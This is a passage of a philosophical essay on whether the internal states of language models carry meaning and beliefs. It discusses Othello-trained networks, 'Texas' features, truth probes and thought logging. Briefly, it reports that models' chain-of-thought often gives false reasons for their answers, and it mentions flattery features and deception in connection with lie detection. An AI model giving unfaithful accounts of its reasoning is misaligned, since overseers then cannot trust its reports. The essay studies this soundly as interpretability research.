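But such results don't refute Duede either. His claim is about what we may assume in general, so it is compatible with finding separable parts in particular networks after a lot of work. Also, the parts found in the addition network each have a role in the network, but having a role doesn't by itself relate a part to something in the world, as the example of the villages on a ring road showed.

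Philosophers of science also disagree about this. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, describes the worry that some parts of a network, such as its weights, may be semantically meaningless. If so, scientists could not draw conclusions about the target from the network's structure. He also reports Emily Sullivan's reply, which compares networks to highly simplified toy models that represent their targets even though many of their details correspond to nothing.

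A network that has meaning only as a whole fails Harnad's version of the criterion, which requires every part to have a meaning. It also has no separate beliefs in the sense of Ramsey and colleagues. It could still have tacit knowledge, because Davies requires only the inputs and outputs to have meaning. For the same reason, we can't infer what any internal state means from an attribution of tacit knowledge.

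### A meaning that readers supply

Harnad did not think that satisfying his own definition was enough for meaning. Someone who tried to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would find that every definition led to more symbols she did not understand. The dictionary is interpretable, since a Chinese speaker would find a meaning for every entry, but nothing in it would let the learner discover what any entry is about.

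Harnad calls a meaning of this kind "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads. The words in a book also have this kind of meaning. We can systematically and correctly assign meanings to them, but the book itself contains only their shapes. Harnad suggested that symbols get a meaning of their own when the system can use its senses to pick out the things they stand for. This is one of several competing theories of what determines meaning.

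The problem affects the evidence from language models more than it may seem. Budding says that these models meet the constraint of semantic description because their inputs and outputs are words, which refer to things by convention. But that convention belongs to the people who write and read the words. A model with the same weights would meet the constraint just as easily if its users had agreed that "Paris" meant Madrid, and we would then have to credit it with tacit knowledge of something false.

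There are exceptions. In *Chess pieces, dog smells, and the symbol-grounding problem*, the blogger jackmastermind points out that some concepts consist entirely of a role in a formal system. Someone who knows how a rook moves and where it starts understands what a rook is, whatever its name or shape. So showing that a state in a chess program has the role of a rook may be enough to show that it represents one.

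Swapping Texas for California gives us some reason to assign meanings systematically. But unlike a rook, which is defined by its role in chess, Texas is a real place, and even a complete account of such swaps would not establish that the "Texas" features concern a piece of land in North America.

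## Deciding what a state is about

The "Texas" features could be about Texas the place, about writing that concerns Texas, or about whichever state has Austin as its capital. All three descriptions fit the experiments on the Dallas prompt, because they imply the same causal relations between activations. To choose between them, we need a theory of content, an account of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another.

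A theory of what a state is about has to allow for mistakes. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a state in a frog's nervous system that is usually caused by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about "fly or bee", and a frog that snaps at a bee has not mistaken it for a fly. A theory with this result gives no way to distinguish a representation from a mere effect.

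### What could determine the content

The simplest theories appeal to correlation. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so if, under suitable background conditions, the state guarantees it. Others require only that the state make it more probable. But one thing can correlate with many others. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it.

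The "Texas" features correlate with Texas only through text. A flood in Texas has no effect on them until someone writes about it and the text ends up in a prompt. They correlate more closely with writing about Texas, so a pure correlation theory favours the view that they are about the writing. The philosopher Jerry Fodor tried to rule out unwanted candidates for what a state is about by asking which connection depends on which. A mule painted with stripes can make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras do. For the "Texas" features, the dependence seems to run both ways, because the writing would not exist without Texas and is also the only thing that connects Texas to the features.

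According to conceptual role theories, a state's meaning consists in its connections with other states in the system, such as what leads to it and what follows from it. The Dallas circuit shows some of these connections, since the features follow from "Dallas" and lead to "Austin" when the prompt asks for a capital. Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that language models can learn conceptual roles from text. They also pointed out that a phrase such as "perpetual motion machine" can be meaningful without referring to anything.

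Millière and Buckner list some difficulties with role theories. If every connection counts toward a feature's meaning, learning one new fact about Houston changes what the features mean. It is also hard to see how connections between internal states could make any of them true or false of a piece of land. A role theory supports a description like "the state that contains Dallas and has Austin as its capital". That description happens to fit Texas, but the theory doesn't explain how the features come to be about the place that fits it.

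Structural theories start from maps, on which the distances between symbols match the distances between places. Internal states might likewise represent things by being related to each other as those things are. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) collects evidence that language models contain such structures. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, the names and numerical codes of some reds, and it could then predict the codes for blues. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in the activations of Llama-2 models from which they could read off the locations of cities and landmarks.

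If Claude 3.5 Haiku contains a similar map, the "Texas" features could be about Texas because of their position on it. But unrelated things can have the same structure, as the villages on the ring road and the numbers modulo 113 did. The philosopher Nicholas Shea therefore also requires that the system's success depend on the match in structure. In the part of the Dallas circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced, nothing depends on where the US states are, so a map elsewhere in the model would not settle what these features are about.

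According to teleosemantic theories, a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking, and it gets this function from a history of selection. If a state helped frogs survive by helping them catch flies, then it is about flies, and it misrepresents a bee that triggers it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give states functions as evolution does, because it keeps the weights that reduce the loss. They consider it irrelevant that training calculates which way to change each weight while mutations are random, because both processes set a standard for normal and abnormal performance.

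A history of selection can still fail to determine what a state is about. The philosopher Karen Neander held that the corresponding state in toads is about small, dark, moving things. But toads that caught such things also caught flies, so survival alone doesn't settle which of the two the state is about. The "Texas" features raise a similar problem. Training to predict the next token rewards whatever helps to predict text, which favours the view that the features are about writing about Texas. Later training that rewards correct answers might favour the view that they are about the place.

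Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, doubts that there is a further fact about what a state represents. She separates the mathematical function that a mechanism computes from the everyday content that scientists ascribe to its states. The function belongs to the scientific theory, while the content is a gloss that connects the mathematics with whatever the scientists wanted to explain. On this view, "Texas" is a good gloss for someone asking how the model answers geography questions, and "writing about Texas" may be better for someone asking how it predicts text. A drawback is that whether the model is mistaken then depends on the gloss. If it repeats a common error about Texas, it is wrong under the first gloss but may be right under the second, since people often write the same thing.

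### Harding's three tests

Harding (2023) stays neutral between these theories in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She proposes an experiment for each of the three conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi took from her: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Many philosophers accept these conditions, which Harding regards as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition.

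To test for information, researchers train a probe to predict the property from the activations, then check it on new inputs. Harding relates the result to mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

information = uncertainty about the property − uncertainty that remains given the activations

Suppose a disc on a game board is equally likely to be black or white, so the uncertainty about its colour is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss, measured in bits, can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. So if a probe has an expected loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the colour.

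To test whether a system uses information about a property, researchers remove that information and check whether the system does worse at its task. This is difficult partly because nobody knows how the later layers extract the information. Harding therefore requires the change to make every plausible probe less certain about the property. She counts a probe as plausible if it is accurate, as simple as its accuracy allows, and suited to what the later layers can compute, but she leaves open exactly which probes qualify. The change must also leave the other information in the activations intact, which is difficult because the same activations usually carry information about many properties.

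To illustrate the test for misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone explains the error by saying that BERT classified "waltzes" as a verb. If the explanation is right, a probe on BERT's activations should also classify the word as a verb, and changing the activations until the probe classifies it as a noun should make BERT accept the sentence.

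Both parts of this test are necessary, because a system can fail at a task even if its representations are accurate. Yetman's example is someone who has an accurate map of Toronto but lines it up the wrong way round and reliably gets lost. Correcting the map would not help, because the mistake is in how the person uses it.

The test also requires a standard for what counts as a mistake. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objects that a state must misrepresent "by its own lights", not merely by an interpreter's. For example, a language model that continues a text with a popular falsehood may be predicting the text perfectly. Millière and Buckner agree. They argue that probes and interventions can show that a state carries information and affects behaviour, but that only a theory of content can supply the standard of correctness, typically by appealing to a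 history of selection. Once we have a standard, if correcting the state fixes the output, that is good but not conclusive evidence that the state had misrepresented the input.

### A network trained on Othello moves

Board games are convenient for such tests because researchers can calculate the correct position after every move. Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and its only task was to predict the next move.

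One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Another version, trained on championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained it without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

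For Harding's information test, we can use the probes that Li and colleagues trained to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer. The nonlinear probe was a small neural network. Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of about 47%.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
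| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe's error rate was about fifteen times lower on the network trained on random games than on the untrained network. This difference rules out the possibility that the probe worked out the position by itself from whatever random weights preserve of the moves. So the trained network's activations carry information about the board in a form that a small probe can read.

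To test whether the network uses the information the probe finds, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black at E6. They had to repeat the change at several layers, because later layers partly restored the original position from earlier activations. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves in the altered position, counting every missing or illegal move as an error. On 1,000 positions that can occur in a game, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the intervention and 2.68 without it. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

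This differs slightly from Harding's test because it replaces the information instead of removing it. As with the swap of Texas for California, general damage is unlikely to explain the result, because the altered network mostly predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The impossible positions are especially informative because the network could not have learned which moves are legal in them by memorizing similar games.

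The same experiment shows that the state can misrepresent. After the intervention, the list of moves still implies a white disc at E6, but the activations indicate a black one, and the network's predictions follow the activations. A fuller version of Harding's test would start with illegal moves that the network predicts without intervention. Researchers would check whether the position decoded by the probe is wrong in these cases, and whether correcting it in the activations makes the predictions legal. The championship network would suit this test better because it makes an illegal prediction about once every 20 moves.

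### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded from their linear probes that the network encodes the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Neel Nanda, who also led the study of modular addition, showed with colleagues in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the encoding is linear, but in terms of whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A linear probe can read the board if the squares are labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". Adding a direction to the activations changes how the network treats a square.

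A small calculation shows why linear probes failed with colours. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's.

| m | t | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Black |
| −1 | −1 | Black |
| 1 | −1 | White |
| −1 | 1 | White |

The disc is black exactly when m and t have the same sign. A linear probe computes a score αm + βt + γ, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The scores for the two black rows add up to 2γ, and so do the scores for the two white rows, so γ would have to be both positive and negative. No linear probe can therefore classify all four rows correctly, but a nonlinear probe can, by multiplying m by t. The measured error rates fit this account. A probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 23.5% of the time,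 and the linear probes did at most slightly better.

The information test can't show whether the network represents a disc's colour or its owner. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out either one from the other, so activations that carry the turn and one of the two also carry the other. How the network uses the state supports "mine or yours". The rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's, whereas a rule stated in terms of colours would need two versions.

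An interchange intervention can separate colour from ownership more directly. It involves copying the network's state for a square with a black disc from black's turn to white's turn. If the state is about colour, the network should treat the disc as black and therefore as the opponent's. If it is about ownership, the network should treat the disc as white's.

So the label "black" was wrong, or at least less accurate, even though a probe could predict colours with an error rate of 1.7% and interventions based on that probe worked. Li and colleagues had chosen the three categories before they trained the probe. A powerful enough probe can convert the network's own categories into the researchers' categories, and the researchers cannot tell from the result that it has done so.

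The interventions count against the view that the state is about the list of moves rather than the discs, even though the moves determine the position. Each intervention changes one square and affects only the predicted moves that depend on it. A single change to the list would not generally do that, and no legal list of moves leads to the impossible positions.

It is harder to say which square a state is about. If we reflect the board along one diagonal, C5 and E3 change places, as do D6 and F4. The starting position stays the same, and every legal game becomes another legal game. The token we call C5 could therefore stand for E3 if we relabelled all the other squares to match, as with the numbers in modular addition. Random games fit both labellings equally well. This may not matter for a purely formal game, just as the name and shape of a rook don't matter in chess, but it would matter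 if someone claimed that the network represented a particular wooden board.

Under a role theory, what a state means may also depend on how the network was trained. Li and colleagues measured how much changing each square affected a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that had an effect were mainly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also had an effect, presumably because good players consider the whole board. If role determines content, states that track the same disc in the two networks may differ in meaning, whereas a theory based on correlation would give them the same content.

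### Later tests of the Othello network

Later studies disagree about how much of the game the network has learned. Keyon Vafa and colleagues reasoned that if two lists of moves lead to the same position, with the same player to move, they must allow the same continuations, so a network with a coherent model of the game should treat them alike. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Vafa and colleagues found that models could do well on the usual tests but differ in how coherent they were. Another group concluded that the Othello network works out moves from positions using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. Millière and Buckner describe these rules as independent and sometimes in conflict.

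This is evidence against a single, consistent algorithm for Othello. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that a particular direction represents who owns a particular disc, because narrow rules can use that information just as general ones can. A state may therefore have clear content even if the procedure that uses it is disorganized.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports more favourable results for seven language models, with up to 99% accuracy in what it calls unsupervised grounding. It defines a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves the world's structure. The results make it less likely that the original finding was a quirk of one network. But "grounding" here refers to the match between a model's features and the layout of the board, so a high score would not show why that match amounts to meaning.

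### Can text connect a network to the world?

In Othello, the rules and the moves determine everything about a position, but Texas has a climate, borders and inhabitants whether or not anyone writes about them. Harnad's symbol grounding problem is how symbols can mean anything without getting their meaning from the people who read them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same problem for the lists of numbers inside language models, and argue that some models trained only on text can overcome it.

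They focus on referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. They argue that this requires both a causal link through which the state carries information about the thing and a history in which the state was selected because carrying that information helped the system. Text can supply the causal link because people who live in the world write it. Most of us know about quarks and ancient cities only through indirect links of this kind.

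They attribute the selection mainly to fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model's answers more helpful and accurate. Suppose most of the training texts wrongly named Houston as the capital of Texas. Next-token prediction would reward "Houston", but fine-tuning for factual accuracy would reward "Austin", because success would then depend on Texas itself and not only on what people write about it. States that survive fine-tuning because they help the model give true answers would have the function of tracking the world.

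This argument faces a difficulty much like the one about toads. The people who rate a model's answers can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all thought that Houston was the capital, fine-tuning would favour "Houston" again. One could then say that the state's function is to track the raters' opinions about Texas. Anyone who holds that it tracks facts about Texas has to argue that the purpose of the selection process is still accuracy, and that the raters' errors are failures of that process. That is plausible when the raters check their facts, but it makes the account depend on the intentions of the people who run the training.

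Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that next-token prediction may be enough in formal domains. In a board game, tracking the position helps predict the next move, so training can select internal states for tracking it. This fits the Othello results well. They also conclude that grounding requires neither a body nor input other than text, and that adding these does not guarantee it. A language model that translates orders into commands for a robot gains no new connection to the world if a separate system does the moving. Recent robotics models whose training links images, actions and success are different, because that training selects some internal states for their practical effects.

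Harnad rejected the argument in *Vector Grounding?*, although he says he only skimmed the paper. He agrees that people can learn most words from other words, and estimates that someone who understands about 1,000 suitable words could learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions alone. But those first words need direct grounding, which is the ability to recognise and handle the things they stand for. Blind people can learn about colour from what others tell them because they connect it with their own experience of the world, but a text-only model has no experience to connect it with. Using vectors instead of symbols doesn't help, since vector algebra is also a way of manipulating symbols by their shapes. Harnad thinks an autonomous robot with abilities close to a human's might succeed where a language model can't.

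The two sides are partly answering different questions. Harnad asks whether words mean anything to the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what its internal states are about, and they deny that having content implies having a mind or understanding language. So a state could be about Texas in their sense even if the model does not understand the word "Texas" in Harnad's.

Goldstein and Levinstein still disagree with Harnad about whether a chain that runs entirely through other people's words can connect a state to a thing. They argue that it can, and note that a representation need not be an effect of what it represents. A barometer indicates a coming storm, for example, but falling pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Harnad could reply that barometers mean something only to the people who read them, and that people who learn about quarks from books already have directly grounded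 words to build on. Swapping activations could not settle whether indirect contact needs a direct starting point, because that depends on what meaning requires.

Experiments can show how much a network infers from indirect evidence. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They argued that it would not know how to reply when an islander described a new invention, such as a catapult. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what causes the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequences from processes with hidden states. The activations came to contain estimates of the hidden state, arranged as the theory of such processes predicts. A network can therefore track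 the source of its data without observing that source. Harnad could accept this and still deny that the estimates mean anything to the network.

It is also possible that neither "Texas" nor any of its rivals is right. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a network's states may not match human concepts, because training and human life reward different things. The Othello network is a mild example. The researchers expected it to represent colours, but it represented ownership, for which there was already a familiar word. Features that group law, government and places in Texas might represent a category we have no word for.

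### Two senses of "grounds"

Saying that a mechanism grounds a claim about meaning can mean either that the mechanism is evidence for the claim or that it makes the claim true. A receipt is evidence that a woman owns a bicycle, but she owns it because she bought it. She would still own it if she lost the receipt, and she could not have become its owner by forging one.

Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of the trained Othello network. This copy would give the same answers as the original. If role in processing determines content, its states would also have the same content. They would have none if function determines content and comes only from selection, because nothing selected them. No experiment on the activations could show which view is right, because every probe and intervention would have the same result on both networks.

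| Theory | Mechanism as evidence | Mechanism as what makes the claim true |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Yes, by showing how inputs lead to the state | Not alone, because the correlation also depends on the world |
| Conceptual role | Yes | Yes, if only roles within the network count |
| Structural resemblance | Yes, by showing that the network relies on the resemblance | In part, because the things it resembles are outside the network |
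| Function | Yes, by showing what the state contributes to the task | Not alone, because the history of selection also matters |
| Egan's gloss | Yes, by showing which glosses are useful | Only for the mathematical description |
| Harnad's direct grounding | Yes | Only if it includes the ability to recognise and handle things |

All these theories accept a network's mechanism as evidence of what its states mean. But the same finding supports different conclusions under different theories, because each theory needs a further premise linking mechanism to meaning. Only a theory on which internal roles alone determine what a state means allows that meaning to be inferred directly from a complete description of the network, and that kind of theory has the most trouble explaining how a state could be about a particular place.

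Under a function theory, the missing premise concerns training. For the "Texas" features, researchers could compare copies of the model saved before, during and after fine-tuning, and remove the features from each to see whether the answers become less accurate. They would need evidence that the features survived because they helped the model to be right about Texas, since a state may also survive training because it makes no difference to the reward.

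## Testing for belief

Suppose the "Texas" features are about Texas. When they are active, the model might represent that Dallas is in Texas, that Dallas is not in Texas, or nothing that could be true or false. Even if it represents a proposition, belief is only one attitude a system could take to that proposition, since people can also hope, fear or suppose that Dallas is in Texas.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) gives examples in which these differences matter in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. If it represents a war breaking out, it may believe this has happened or have it as a goal. In both examples, the list of active concepts would look the same either way.

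### A log of a system's attitudes

Chalmers's programme of propositional interpretability aims to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. Its central challenge, thought logging, is to build a second system that lists a network's attitudes over time, given the facts about the network's computation and, where they matter, about its environment. For a chess program, a very simple log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

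The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody knows a person that completely, but researchers can know nearly everything about the computation in a neural network.

A complete log would be impossible, because anyone who believes that Dallas is in Texas arguably also believes that Dallas is in Texas or it is raining, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent attitudes, those active at a given time, which a network would encode in its activations. Dispositional attitudes, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights. This weakens the objection by Ramsey and colleagues that activations are too brief to be beliefs, since a brief activation could still be a judgement.

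He also allows "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind, so a thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of 70. Researchers can then look for belief-like states without first settling whether a network has a mind, but finding one is not evidence that the network has beliefs in the sense that people do.

Chalmers assesses whether several existing methods could produce a thought log. Probes can already detect whole propositions in simple settings. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues gave a language model short texts about small invented worlds, then trained probes on its activations to detect, for example, whether a chest contained a key. But each proposition needed its own probe, so the method could not find a proposition that nobody had thought of. Training a probe also requires knowing which propositions are true, and it's not clear how to extend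 the method to goals.

In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly solved the problem of needing a separate probe for each proposition. They trained one probe to find people and another to find countries. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in Peru, these two probes can find the four names but not who lives where. A third probe checked which person and country shared values in a particular part of the activations, which is how the model binds them together. The method could then report that Greg lives in Italy, but it worked only for the kinds of relation the researchers had prepared.

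Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of candidates in advance, so they are better suited to open-ended logging. Chalmers discusses one that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, according to labels that Claude had helped to produce. One could log the active features for every token, but most would represent concepts at best, and some might not even do that. For example, a feature that is active when the model flatters someone might reflect a tendency to flatter, which the model could have without thinking about flattery. A few features may represent whole propositions, such as that some code is unsafe, but there are far too many propositions for each to have its own feature.

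Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is an unreliable thought log, even though it is written in sentences and can mention goals and probabilities. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often give false reasons for their answers in this text. It also omits many of the attitudes a log should contain, and a model that doesn't reason in writing provides none of them. Training such a model to report its internal states accurately would require solving the problem of thought logging first.

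### Four conditions on a belief

None of these methods includes a criterion for deciding whether an internal state is a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions. They are looking for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and that the model uses to work out what to write. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

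| Condition | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tag is mostly right about things the model should know | Decode it for settled factual sentences and compare it with the facts |
| Coherence | The tags fit together logically | Compare sentences with their negations, paraphrases and combinations |
| Uniformity | The same decoding works for different subjects | Train a probe on cities, then test it on numbers or plants |
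| Use | The model relies on the tag as one relies on a belief | Change the tag and check whether the answers get worse in the expected way |

Accuracy and use resemble Harding's tests for information and use, but the other two conditions are specific to belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. They apply this requirement only to matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Similarly, a linguist learning an unknown language starts by assuming that the speakers are right about whether it is raining, but does not assume this about monetary policy.

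One can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model can't be confident both that it is and that it isn't. Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to find a truth-like state without any labels. The probabilities decoded for a sentence and its negation should add up to 1. But if a probe gives them 0.9 and 0.1, reversing every value gives 0.1 and 0.9, which also add up to 1. Coherence alone therefore can't distinguish a tag for truth from a tag for falsity. It also can't rule out a tag for what most Westerners believe, since that would be roughly coherent too.

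Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model could track truth differently for each subject, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense. But it would have no single belief-like representation across subjects, and researchers could not use what they learned about one subject to read the model's beliefs about another.

To illustrate use, they give a prompt that says it is raining and offers an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If the model uses its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" as a belief, pushing that representation towards falsity should make it choose the newspaper. Choosing the apple would suggest more general damage to the model. For most tasks, it is harder to predict how a false belief should change the model's behaviour. Honest and deceptive systems both do better with true beliefs, but they write different things.

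### The search for a truth direction

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to tell true sentences from false ones using only a language model's activations. It did very well on their data, but Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data contained no negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Training the classifier on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem, so the classifier had not found a general representation of truth.

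Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a simpler structure. They plotted the activations for true and false statements and saw the two groups separate along a line. Probes trained on one set of statements also worked on others. Their most successful probe uses a "truth direction", which is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. If the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, the truth direction would be (2, 0). Adding it to the activations for a typical false statement would make them look like those for a true one.

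To test whether the model relies on the direction, they asked it whether a statement was true, shifted its activations along the direction, and measured the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False". The shift made the model treat false statements as true and vice versa. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes that directions from the difference in averages had a larger effect than those from the other probes. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an online post, includes results for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, in which the probes seemed to generalise better in the larger models.

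These experiments support accuracy and one limited kind of use, answering questions about truth. They give less support to uniformity, because the direction for statements about cities differed from the direction for negated statements about the same cities. Marks and Tegmark considered the possibility that a model has several truth directions and no unified one.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained this difference with two directions that, according to Friedman and Duede's summary in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), make up a truth subspace. One is a general truth direction, and the other is sensitive to polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. A simplified version with values of 1 and −1 shows how this could mislead a probe.

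| Sentence | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The two directions always agree on affirmative sentences, so training a probe only on those doesn't determine how much weight each direction should get. If the probe weights them equally, it classifies every affirmative sentence correctly but does no better than chance on negated ones. If it gives the polarity-sensitive direction more weight, it gets every negated sentence wrong. This may explain much of the drop that Levinstein and Herrmann found, though not why training on other negated sentences didn't help.

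Friedman and Duede think a network would be very unlike us if it had a direction for truth that it seldom or never used. But in the table, the polarity-sensitive value for each sentence is the truth value of the sentence without "not". A model might first judge whether Paris is in Japan and then reverse the result, which is a sensible way to deal with negation. This would fit another finding by Marks and Tegmark, that probes for logically more complex sentences work better at later layers. A separate test would be needed to find out whether real models do this.

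In July 2026, Mendozza and Søgaard applied all four conditions in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on the running list of numbers that each layer adds to, and on the output of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard theories, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play roughly the role of a belief.

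This is the best support so far for calling such states belief-like, and it improves on the evidence from 2023. However, the uniformity result depends on varied training data. It shows that one direction can work for several subjects, which is easier to achieve than finding a direction with one subject and then using it for an unfamiliar one. A truth direction also doesn't establish propositional modularity, because the same direction applies to every sentence and doesn't show that the model stores each belief separately. In all these experiments, the researchers supply the proposition as a sentence in the prompt, which avoids the problem of how concepts combine. Producing a thought log would also require finding the propositions.

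### Truth or what people accept

These data sets contain only sentences whose truth the researchers could settle. The true ones also tend to be widely accepted, easy to check online and endorsed by experts. An internal state that tracks one of these properties instead of truth could therefore pass the tests for accuracy and coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein raise this problem themselves, and Friedman and Duede repeat it. It seems especially serious for language models because they learn from what people write.

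Part of the answer is to use sentences for which truth and popular opinion differ. Many people think that bats are blind, so a tag for popular opinion should mark "Bats are blind" as true. A tag for truth should mark it as false, but mark "Many people think that bats are blind" as true. Arithmetic also helps, because hardly anyone has an opinion on whether 48,217 plus 6,905 is 55,122 until they work it out, so there is no popular opinion for the tag to track.

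No data set can exclude every rival, because the labels will always match what the researchers accept. The same is true of a child whose beliefs all come from an encyclopedia, yet we don't conclude that her beliefs are only about what the encyclopedia says. If she later sees good evidence that an entry is wrong, she changes her mind about the subject but still remembers what the entry says. One could test a model the same way by giving it strong evidence against a popular view and checking whether the tag follows the evidence while the model can still say what the popular view is.

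In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a system can track truth as a means to some other goal, such as predicting text. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, but being right about where the predators were helped them reproduce. Whether language models track truth in this way is a question for experiments. The fact that they are trained to predict text therefore doesn't show that a truth direction tracks only acceptance, but it does mean that high accuracy on well-known facts is weak evidence that it tracks anything more.

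### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede's main objection concerns the attitude rather than the content. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they distinguish believing something from accepting it. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding what to do. A nurse may treat every blood sample as infectious while believing that most are not. What she accepts guides her actions, fits together logically and can cover many subjects. The accuracy condition would rule out this case, because most of the samples are harmless, but it can't rule out acceptance of things that happen to be true. A state could therefore meet all four conditions and still be acceptance rather than belief.

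Philosophers usually distinguish belief from acceptance by what makes each change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake.

| Change to the situation | If the state is belief | If the state is acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake becomes much more costly, but the evidence stays the same | It should stay the same | It may change |
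| New evidence appears, but the cost of a mistake stays the same | It should change | It may stay the same |
| The task asks the system to assume something for the sake of argument | It should stay the same | It may change |

Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse for this purpose and that designing suitable data would be a research project in itself. They conclude that researchers should study behaviour first. But the problem they describe is more a lack of suitable data than a limit of probes. Once researchers have a truth direction, they can measure it on prompts that vary the stakes and the evidence separately, and compare the results with the model's behaviour.

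The findings on context so far don't clearly favour either side. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tested how the output of truth probes changes when other sentences come before the one being judged. Relevant sentences changed the output, as they should if the state responds to evidence. But sentences that should have made no difference also changed it, more often than a stable belief would allow. This need not mean that the state is acceptance, since it might be a poor sort of belief, or the probe might also be picking up something else. Human beliefs may depend on context too. According to the fragmentation theories that Friedman and Duede mention, a person can have different beliefs in different situations.

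For some purposes, one could also use Chalmers's generalized attitudes without choosing between belief and acceptance. But belief and acceptance lead to different predictions when the stakes change. An engineer who relies on a model's "belief" that a valve is closed would want to know whether that "belief" depends on how much the task seems to matter.

### More than one log that fits

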